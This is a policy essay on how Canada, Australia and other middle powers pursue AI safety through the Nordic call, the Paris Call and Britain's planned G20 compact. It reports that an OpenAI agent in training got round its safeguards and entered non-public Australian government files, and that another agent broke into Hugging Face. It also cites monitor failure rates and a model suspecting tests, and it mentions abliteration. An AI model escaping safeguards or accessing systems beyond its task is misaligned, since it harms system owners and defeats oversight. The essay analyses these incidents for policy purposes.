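Australia has tried to secure some access by agreement. Anthropic promised to share findings about its models' abilities and to work with the Australian institute on joint evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. The same agreement is meant to attract investment, including in the energy grid. Ayres said it showed that Australia was "open for business", as LabOnline's *Australia signs AI collaboration agreement with Anthropic* reported. Attracting investment is a reasonable aim for an industry minister, but his department also hosts the institute, which may have to publish unfavourable findings about an investor's model.

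Small institutes can do more on subjects that don't require access to models before release. Canada and Australia together led the Network's work on the risks of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Fraudsters can make deepfakes with freely available models, which a small team can also study.

### Canada's scientists and its own developer

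Canada's main advantage is its researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who developed some of the ideas behind today's AI, all built much of their careers there. The country has three national AI institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, and the 2026 strategy pays for about 70 more research positions.

Many governments learn about the risks of AI from work that Bengio helps to lead, through the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel. His role gives Canada a good reputation but not control over the work, and he would lose influence if other countries thought he spoke for the Canadian government.

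Canada is also investing C$150 million in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, three times what the strategy gives the safety institute, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and can oversee the agents that frontier companies deploy. If LawZero succeeds, its AI could help every country, including those without any testers, but only if the companies use it, which Canada cannot make them do.

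The government has more influence over Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. The strategy presents Cohere as one of the few frontier developers, and officials want to help it sell abroad as a trusted alternative to foreign models. Yet Cohere's safety framework came last in the audit by Stelling and colleagues.

Canada plans to act as an "anchor customer" for its technology companies and to take stakes in some of the most promising. It could ask Cohere for a better framework in return. This would require no new law or help from Washington, and it would make Canadian advice to other countries' developers more convincing.

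The strategy's main goal, however, is to get more people to use AI. About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, so the strategy treats safety largely as a way to win their trust. Safety and wider use are often compatible aims, but an honest tester will sometimes have to advise people against using a product.

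### What Carney asked of middle powers

Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the rules-based order had broken down and would not return. He argued that great powers were using trade and finance to coerce others, and that a middle power negotiating alone with one of them negotiates from weakness. He asked middle powers to stop pretending that the old rules still protected them, to become less dependent, and to form different coalitions for different problems.

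The speech was mostly about trade and security. Canada's AI strategy applies the same thinking to a field "dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, whose members are supposed to share computing infrastructure, use common models and agree on standards for evaluating them. By June, Canada counted 11 recent partnerships covering AI.

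These partnerships mix safety with industrial policy. Canada wants its allies to adopt common tests and to buy Canadian AI. Other governments may reasonably wonder whether Canada promotes a test because it is the best one or because it suits Canadian companies. Publishing the methods and letting other institutes repeat the tests would help answer that.

In mid-June, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss whether middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, should set their own limits on AI companies. They spoke on condition of anonymity. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one who had recently been to California said people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the US government to act in good faith.

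Another participant, an adviser, was more sceptical and said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the means to back up such a demand. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. One adviser also complained that the Davos speech had led to little meaningful action.

The case for Canadian leadership is strongest where a coalition needs scientific credibility and a host that other governments trust. Canada offers both and, unlike Australia, has a seat in the G7. The case is much weaker where a coalition has to withhold something that developers need. Carney does not seem to insist on leading. At the G7 summit that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and BetaKit notes that Carney reportedly agreed the Americans could lead one.

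### The September meeting and a board for AI

On 18 September 2026, Solomon convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), which the Cabinet Office also published in London, gives only the meeting's date and purpose, not the countries that took part. Solomon said he had spoken to other G20 countries about AI safety that day, so at least some of the ministers probably came from the G20.

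Four days later he discussed a more specific idea with his G7 counterparts, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested the previous week that such a body could resemble the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 founded that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could agree on standards for the financial system.

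The Financial Stability Board has no legal power of its own. When its members agree on a standard for large banks, they apply it through their own laws. A technology stability board could work in the same way without a treaty, but only if its members could require something of AI developers. The EU can do so, but Canada cannot yet force a company to submit a model or delay a release, so a Canadian official on the board would have little power to enforce its standards at home.

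The September meeting has produced no published agreement, and by early December the board was still a proposal. Carney signed the Nordic call for control of frontier models on 21 September, and Canada renewed its partnership with Britain in October, but neither created a board. When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading international efforts, Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to planned domestic rules on chatbots and the money for Bengio.

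### An OpenAI agent on an Australian government website

Australia's most useful contribution so far came from an accident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a website run by Services Australia, the agency that handles welfare and health payments. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reported that OpenAI took three months to disclose the incident.

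On 23 September, two days after signing the Nordic call, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that the OpenAI agent had reached both public and non-public files of a health statistics service, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the agent was still in training and had got round its safeguards. Within a week, the government told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems.

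Albanese's department, PM&C, also examined how the government and OpenAI had handled the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says OpenAI was constructive after first notifying Services Australia, but finds that the company disclosed the incident too late and in the wrong way. PM&C expects more incidents of this kind, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed similar ones in other countries.

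The review also criticizes the government. Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but not for an AI system that breaks in while carrying out an ordinary task. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy. The review recommends that technical agencies share information faster with the national cyber coordinator, and that departments replace old systems and connect fewer of them to the internet.

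These repairs are a good place for any middle-sized country to start because they don't need a developer's consent. Even with better security, though, Australia could have learned only from OpenAI that a company's agent was behaving unpredictably.

The review therefore recommends that the Australian government consider making it mandatory to report misaligned behaviour, as well as cyber incidents, within a fixed time. OpenAI must already report serious incidents to the EU under its code of practice, but Australia has no right to that information.

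PM&C also wants closer ties with developers. It suggests exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to do research and safety work in Australia, which would increase the government's leverage. This could work, since a company with offices and laboratories in Australia has more to lose there. But the government would also lose more if the company left, and may become reluctant to punish the company. A reporting duty would be safer if the government wrote it into law before developers invested.

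### Cooperation abroad and rules at home

Australia came close to having rules specifically for AI. The previous industry minister, Ed Husic, spent a year consulting companies and said in January 2025 that the government was in the final stages of developing mandatory guidelines. When an interviewer reminded his successor, Tim Ayres, of this, Ayres said he was building on Husic's work and then talked about the new institute. The national AI plan that followed contained no binding requirements, according to the law firm Gadens (2025).

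The Australian government relies instead on laws about privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and work, most of which apply whatever technology someone uses. One advantage is that regulators already know how to apply these laws. Another is that if a bank's software discriminates against a customer, it should not matter whether the software counts as AI. But these laws mainly protect Australians from those who sell or use a product, and they are poorly suited to a foreign developer whose unreleased agent ends up accessing a government website.

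Canada's record is similar. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The 2026 strategy promises new laws on privacy and online safety, but the legal guide Legal 500 pointed out that it set no date for the online safety law, although the government had just introduced a bill, C-34. Some experts criticised the strategy for its lack of detail, and it contained nothing new on legislation to prevent AI harms, according to a news report reprinted by the Canadian Franchise Association, *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*.

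Critics can therefore argue that both governments do more on AI safety abroad than at home. This criticism is fairer to make of Canada, which is asking other countries to help evaluate models before release while its own safety plans do not require developers to submit them. Australia has at least published a review that calls for "meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct, although the review recommends only that ministers consider a reporting law.

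Canada and Australia have decent reasons not to require a full national test of every model. Companies can delay releasing a model there more easily than in the EU, and separate tests would duplicate work that Britain does better. These reasons apply much less to incident reporting. A developer that must already report incidents to the EU could send a similar form to Canada and Australia with little extra work, and would be unlikely to abandon two rich markets over it.

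### What the two countries exchange

Canada and Australia have an agreement on AI safety, which the Australian government published in March 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers shared research, testing methods and staff exchanges. It creates no legal duties and commits neither side to any spending. Its deadlines are more exact than those in many such texts. Officials had to name contact points within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days, by the beginning of September.

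The memorandum does not authorise the two institutes to share classified information. This matters little for a paper on deepfakes but a lot for an incident like the one at Services Australia, where the details might show attackers how to repeat it. Both countries can use Five Eyes channels for such material, but their AI institutes would need a separate arrangement to benefit from those channels.

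Each country also depends on Britain for things it cannot easily provide itself. When the British and Canadian institutes first agreed to cooperate in 2024, Britain promised to share its priority access to public research computers for their joint work, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. Australia's agreement with Britain lets its new institute learn from more experienced testers. In return, Canada offers its researchers, and Australia can offer a detailed account of what happens when an agent breaks into a government system.

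Australia could also do more for its neighbours. In *Australia and Singapore secure AI cooperation*, Husic announced a renewed agreement with Singapore, which has one of the region's strongest testing teams. Pacific island states have far fewer experts and need the help more. Yet the Australian institute's account of its international work mentions the Network and the International AI Safety Report but no programme for the Pacific. The institute could start by testing widely used models in languages such as Tok Pisin and Samoan, as the Network has done in Kiswahili and Telugu, and by passing on warnings about incidents.

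Such warnings would be more useful if Canada and Australia both required developers to report serious failures, with the same deadlines and the same form. The two governments, on opposite sides of the Pacific, could then alert each other and their neighbours. Neither country needs a frontier developer, a larger institute or American permission to pass such a law.

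## The Nordic call and the Paris Call: two coalitions of autumn 2026

Carney and Albanese both signed the Nordic call for tighter control of frontier models in September 2026. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated it, though neither country has a leading AI developer. Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Fewer countries signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers did. No company has promised to take the steps in the Nordic call, which mostly go further than those in the Paris Call.

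### A forerunner with a deadline

A year earlier, scientists and former politicians had tried to get governments to agree on a few outright bans. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), announced their campaign on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 supporters, according to holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). He argued that if countries cannot agree on what to do with AI, they should at least agree on what it must never do.

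The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign defines a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Examples of such uses and behaviours include letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign does not insist on any particular ban and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

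More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have now signed. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and several well-known researchers in Beijing. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed too, although it has not yet published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

The campaign calls red lines the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, where the United States and China have already accepted the principle. A ban on dangerous hacking agents is much harder, because governments would first have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous and how to test for them, and then get access to the models. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to agree by February 2025 on which abilities are too dangerous, but they did not.

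### Five days from phone calls to a launch

On 16 September 2026, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Støre had been phoning colleagues abroad. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Over 1,000 American AI workers had asked for a slowdown, and Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had warned about the pace of development. Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

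At that point he was still discussing with other leaders how to respond. Five days later, he and Stubb published their call, so they probably gathered most of the signatures within days. They timed it for the opening week of the UN General Assembly, when many heads of government are in New York.

The summer's accidents had also made the subject more urgent. The call mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems, as OpenAI's agent had done at Hugging Face. Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel warned on the day of the launch that current safeguards were "unravelling".

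### Twenty countries, or 21, or 22

The call launched with 22 signatures from 20 countries, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Signatures outnumbered countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, while Aguirre wrote of 22 countries. Both could have counted signatures instead of countries, but the call was open to further leaders, so one more country may have joined overnight.

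Eight of the twenty countries are EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the ten members of the Network of testing institutes took part, counting the Commission as representing the EU, so the group has more technical knowledge than its lack of leading developers might suggest.

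Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. France's absence was awkward because the country had hosted the 2025 summit and is home to Mistral, so Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put it in the headline. Sweden, the largest Nordic country, was also missing from the launch list.

### What the Nordic call asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland in 2026, is about 250 words long. It starts from the principle that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and comply with international law, but it does not define control. The principle could cover both a person who can stop an agent at any moment and one who reads a log of its actions the next day, although the first has much more control.

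The leaders then make three requests, each to a different group.

Under the call, companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". This demand is stronger than anything in the summit declarations, and it addresses the main weakness of Britain's institute, its dependence on developers' goodwill. But only a legislature can make testing mandatory, because a company can always change its own policy. The signatories did not promise to pass such a law, though the EU already has one. The call does not specify how much time or what kind of access would be sufficient.

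Testing before release would also have missed some of the accidents that prompted the call. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June was still in training. To prevent such an accident, someone has to examine the model and the computers it runs on long before release.

**Governments and regional organisations** should agree on common standards, tell one another about serious accidents, and help countries in every region get scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. The signatories could do most of this themselves. Australia learned of the June break-in only three months later. If its fellow signatories had received an earlier report of a similar incident, they could have warned it.

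The promise of help for every region probably made the call more attractive to Kenya and South Africa, since developing countries had put such help first at the UN meeting in Geneva. This request also most obviously costs money, but the text does not mention funding.

**UN member states** should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. "Enable" could mean that the institution develops methods for checking a company's claims about its computing power or test results, and leaves the inspections to national authorities.

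The institution's third function would be to call governments together when a test showed that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help. The governments would then decide what to do. The institution could not order the developer to stop, but a meeting could still be valuable if it happened within days and gave every government the same facts. This would require agreed thresholds, reliable tests and a developer willing to show governments the results.

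The English text says only that states would meet when models cross the limits. This is easy to misread, and *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) told Norwegian readers that the institution would summon the states that cross the limits.

The leaders' remarks went further than the call itself. Støre said development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it, but the call doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Stubb urged UN members to act so that the world would have institutions that could set standards and follow up on verification, while the call only asks them to explore the idea. The 22 signatories presumably found a study easier to accept than a commitment.

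### Macron brings in the companies

Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. Altman, Amodei, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United States did not sign the Paris Call.

*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed the first signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research and policy groups, including Bengio's LawZero. The next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. It omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation. Britain's late addition is less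 surprising, because Burnham had joined the discussion on the first day (*PM call with President Macron of France*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

France had thus won over two other important countries that were missing in September, but only five of the twenty countries behind the Nordic call signed in Paris. Germany, Singapore, Kenya, Australia and the European Commission were on neither list.

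| | Nordic call, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries and ten companies at first; nine of each a day later |
| What companies should do | Accept mandatory testing before release by evaluators with sufficient access | Disclose abilities and known risks; support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; be able to shut models down |
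| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, help every region | Clarify liability, offer whistleblowers safe channels, improve incident reporting |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Verification | A possible international institution to enable it | A stated priority, with outside evaluation but no new body |
| Main absentees | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India; all companies | United States, China, India; Google, Meta, SpaceX |

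### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They give the Network a role in making results easier to compare. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test tools and results.

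This is one of the more useful promises, because anyone can check whether the repository exists. It also calls for more openness than the EU's code of practice does. Much will depend on who decides what is sensitive, because a company might withhold an embarrassing result by claiming it would help attackers, and outsiders could hardly dispute that without seeing the result.

In the second part, on responsibility, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. What this requires depends entirely on national law. Developers in the EU already have to meet such standards. Canada has none for frontier models, so a company could keep this promise there without changing anything.

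Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways that fit "existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company that gives outsiders limited access today could probably continue to do so.

The shutdown promise is better. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the stage at which OpenAI's agent escaped, so the Paris Call goes further than the Nordic one on this point. But it does not specify when a company must use the mechanism, and it cannot apply to copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

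On those copies, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people remove a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which alters the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. They add that open models benefit research, innovation and safety. Hugging Face and Mistral depend on open models and could hardly have signed a ban.

The third part is about warnings. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also want a common way to classify incidents and timely information about cases in which developers lose control of an AI system. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for employees who report serious risks, which each country can set up by itself. These channels could matter a great deal, because employees may know of an accident months before any government does.

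Compared with what companies promised in Seoul, the Paris Call adds shutdown mechanisms, published findings and protection for people who raise concerns. It leaves out thresholds and the promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. It mentions the Seoul commitments only as earlier groundwork. The list of priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the word "verification", but the Canadian government's version does not, which suggests that the drafters were still changing the text on the day.

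### More ambition or more builders

The November text, whose signatories included AI companies, is weaker than the September text. Leaders wanted evaluators to have "sufficient access" in September, but the companies offered in November to support evaluation "where appropriate". The leaders also wanted to explore creating an institution, while the November signatories would explore whether any mechanism was useful at all. Governments and companies only sign promises they can accept, so a text usually becomes weaker as drafters add signatories who would have to change their behaviour.

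The number of signatories matters less, because countries such as Kazakhstan and Iceland have no frontier developer to test and could sign a demand for mandatory testing while giving up almost nothing. Twenty such countries can agree on a strong text more easily than the United States and one of its companies can. The strong wording of the Nordic call is therefore little evidence of what its signatories would accept if they had something to lose. Few of them have passed a law requiring what they asked companies to do.

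The companies' presence cannot explain every difference either. Macron may have preferred softer wording anyway, and the text does not show who asked for which phrase. Five governments accepted both versions within seven weeks.

There is still a good case for the Nordic approach. Leaders who do not have to satisfy developers can state what they think safety requires, and others can measure weaker texts against it. The landmine ban spread without the United States, but countries that made mines could join it and stop making them. By contrast, none of the leaders who signed the Nordic call can stop a training run in California, so their text will change little unless they persuade someone who can or use their own markets to demand it.

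The case for the Paris approach is that companies have information nobody else has. Only OpenAI could have told Australia in June that its agent had entered a government website. A modest promise from OpenAI to report such accidents quickly may be more useful than a stronger demand from twenty governments that the company has not accepted. Altman and Amodei had told the UN Security Council on 23 September that they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, so the Paris Call asked them for something they already publicly supported.

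That is also its weakness, because a promise that requires little of a company may not change how the company acts. Some signatories, such as Mistral and Cohere, also have a poor record on their Seoul promises. SaferAI, which audited the companies' frameworks, still signed the Paris Call, which suggests that some of the companies' critics consider a weak common text better than none.

The promises are harder to keep because some companies stayed out. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google, Meta and SpaceX, and several developers had already made their pledges to pause conditional on what their competitors do. The White House could also prevent American companies from keeping a promise made in Paris to share information with other governments. Britain's early access to models failed in September when the White House intervened.

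### Criticism, replies and what came next

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN but thought they fell far short. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and hold executives criminally responsible in serious cases. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and for countries to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements.

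The Nordic call's signatories could act on some of these demands without waiting for a UN institution. The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model. Norway or Kenya could pass a similar law, though a developer would find it easier to leave a small market than to meet an expensive requirement. A halt to recursive self-improvement would need the cooperation of other countries, because most of the leading laboratories are in countries that did not sign.

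NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, asked the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call changes. He conceded that the question was fair and replied that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research. This is a reasonable answer for a country of Norway's size, as long as something more specific follows the call.

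Segerie's organisation, CeSIA, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Macron overstated the result when he announced that he had obtained commitments from everyone, including on independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. Bessent took part but did not sign for the United States, and the companies did not promise independent evaluation in every case. CeSIA's criticism is fair, but fewer developers would probably have supported a text with fines or agreed limits on risk.

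So far there has been more diplomacy than action. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, the Cabinet Office announced. Britain's main initiative is the Manchester Compact, which it wants to negotiate during its G20 presidency. Guterres's proposal later that month for a framework with independent oversight resembles the Nordic call's third request but has a one-year deadline.

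LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the ten voluntary Dumfries House Principles in early December, which grew out of their meeting with King Charles in Scotland. Google's signature shows that it is willing to sign some voluntary texts. The companies can now choose among several sets of promises, so governments will find it harder to hold them all to the same one.

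The Red Lines campaign had given governments until the end of December 2026 to agree on an enforceable list of bans. With less than four weeks left, they had not done so, and neither the Nordic call nor the Paris Call contains such a list. The Paris Call's signatories could still do something useful quickly by opening the promised repository and putting their first test results in it, but they have set no date for either.

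## Britain's G20 plan and the problem of including the United States and China

The United States and China stayed out of the Nordic call and the Paris Call, but both belong to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants its leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in Manchester that November. India and Brazil, which are outside the Network of testing institutes, are also members. The G20 therefore includes most of the governments that a deal on frontier AI would need, but any of them can block a deal there.

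### A letter and four guardrails

Burnham took office in July 2026. In September he announced that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He wanted governments to make the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). According to Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Britain's best claim to be a broker is the institute, which keeps it in touch with both the United States and China.

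In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, the AI Security Institute's directors warned that companies now use AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and one of them published the transcript (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

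*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes the evidence in the letter. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures show how much the companies use AI, but not how much it speeds up their research.

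In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. The figure rose to 51% when the transcripts included the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A developer relying on such a model to supervise other models would miss many violations. The model also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested, so it may perform worse in real use.

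On 30 November Burnham proposed four guardrails for the compact:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
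4. **AI for good.** The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

No developer can yet guarantee that it meets the first guardrail because, according to the directors' letter, nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". Governments won't keep today's models off the market, as a literal reading of the guardrail would require, so the final text will more likely ask developers to work towards control. Governments could turn the second and third guardrails into duties much sooner, because a company can file a report or admit an inspector without solving a scientific problem.

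The Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The summit is two weeks after the announcement, so other governments will have little time to study the standards before discussing them. The United States will hand the G20 presidency to Britain at the summit.

Burnham then has 11 months until his own summit. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half that time, if the company's figures are right. Barker also thinks the prime minister's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about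 AI risks?*, 2026).

### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting for a common standard would spare companies from having to satisfy a British rule now and a different G20 rule later. Companies would also have less reason to keep new models out of Britain if other large markets had the same requirements.

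But the G20 cannot impose duties on a company, so each member would have to carry out the compact through its own laws. Britain will therefore need a law even if the plan succeeds. If ministers began drafting it only after the Manchester summit, it could hardly take effect before 2028. They could instead write the law during 2027 and let its main duties start once other countries had adopted similar ones. Writing it early would also help Britain persuade other governments, which may ask why it wants them to accept checks it has not required at home.

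### How the G20 decides

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no way to punish a member that breaks its commitments. The presidency passes to another country every year, and that country sets the agenda, chairs the talks and provides the staff. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the text by consensus, so a member that objects to a sentence can usually keep it out.

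As G20 host, Britain can put AI at the top of the agenda without other members' approval, but the next host can move it down again. A compact that needed regular meetings or a shared database would have to rely on another organisation, such as the OECD, which is already working on a common format for incident reports.

The G20 has a fairly cooperative record on AI. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. This shows that American and Chinese negotiators can agree on wording, but it is weak evidence that they would accept limits, because the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China during the last part of that period.

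### What ministers agreed in September

Britain also has to deal with a G20 joint statement that it helped to adopt three months before Burnham announced his guardrails. G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued the statement on 2 September 2026. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the consensus "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He also said that all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

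In the statement, the G20 ministers want each country to write its own rules and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though governments may still discuss the subject with one another. They expect consumers to decide through free competition which AI models suit them best. The text covers skills, patents and copyright, technical standards and supply chains, but does not mention frontier models, loss of control or incident reporting.

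The ministers also adopted principles for technology policy, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, write new ones only to fill gaps, consider what people lose when a technology arrives late, and keep international cooperation voluntary. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* described the outcome as a call to refrain from rules that hinder innovation.

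The September texts leave Britain more room than that headline suggests. No sector's regulator has rules for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and the principles allow new regulation to fill such gaps. The ministers also want to advance the science of measuring AI, which is the institute's speciality. A compact that gave all members the same definitions but let each write its own law would respect their sovereignty. Independent verification is harder to reconcile with the statement, because a government could cite the sentence on sovereignty when refusing to let foreign experts into its laboratories.

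China has a different objection. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, said in Chapel Hill that the UN should be the main channel for international AI standards, as Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reported. Standards drafted by a British institute would not go through that channel unless a UN body took them up.

Jiang also called open source part of AI's nature and a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. That view could clash with the fourth guardrail. Burnham told the MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", but once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot choose who uses them. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American ones mostly do not, so Beijing could see the guardrail as a rule aimed at Chinese companies. Britain could avoid part of this dispute by restricting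 only models that cross an agreed danger threshold, wherever they were made.

### Incident reporting, worked through

The second guardrail's only requirement on incidents is that developers report them quickly. A hypothetical case shows what negotiators would still have to settle. An American company's agent, still in training, escapes its test environment and copies patient files from a hospital in Indonesia, a G20 member. This closely resembles what happened in Australia in June 2026.

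Negotiators would first have to define an incident. If the definition required death or serious injury, the company would not have to report, because nobody at the hospital was hurt. If it covered every occasion on which a model ignored an instruction, officials would receive more reports than they could handle. A workable definition might cover any unauthorised entry into an outside system, and any escape from monitoring or shutdown that was not part of a deliberate test, even if no harm followed. Other developers could then learn from near misses before someone gets hurt.

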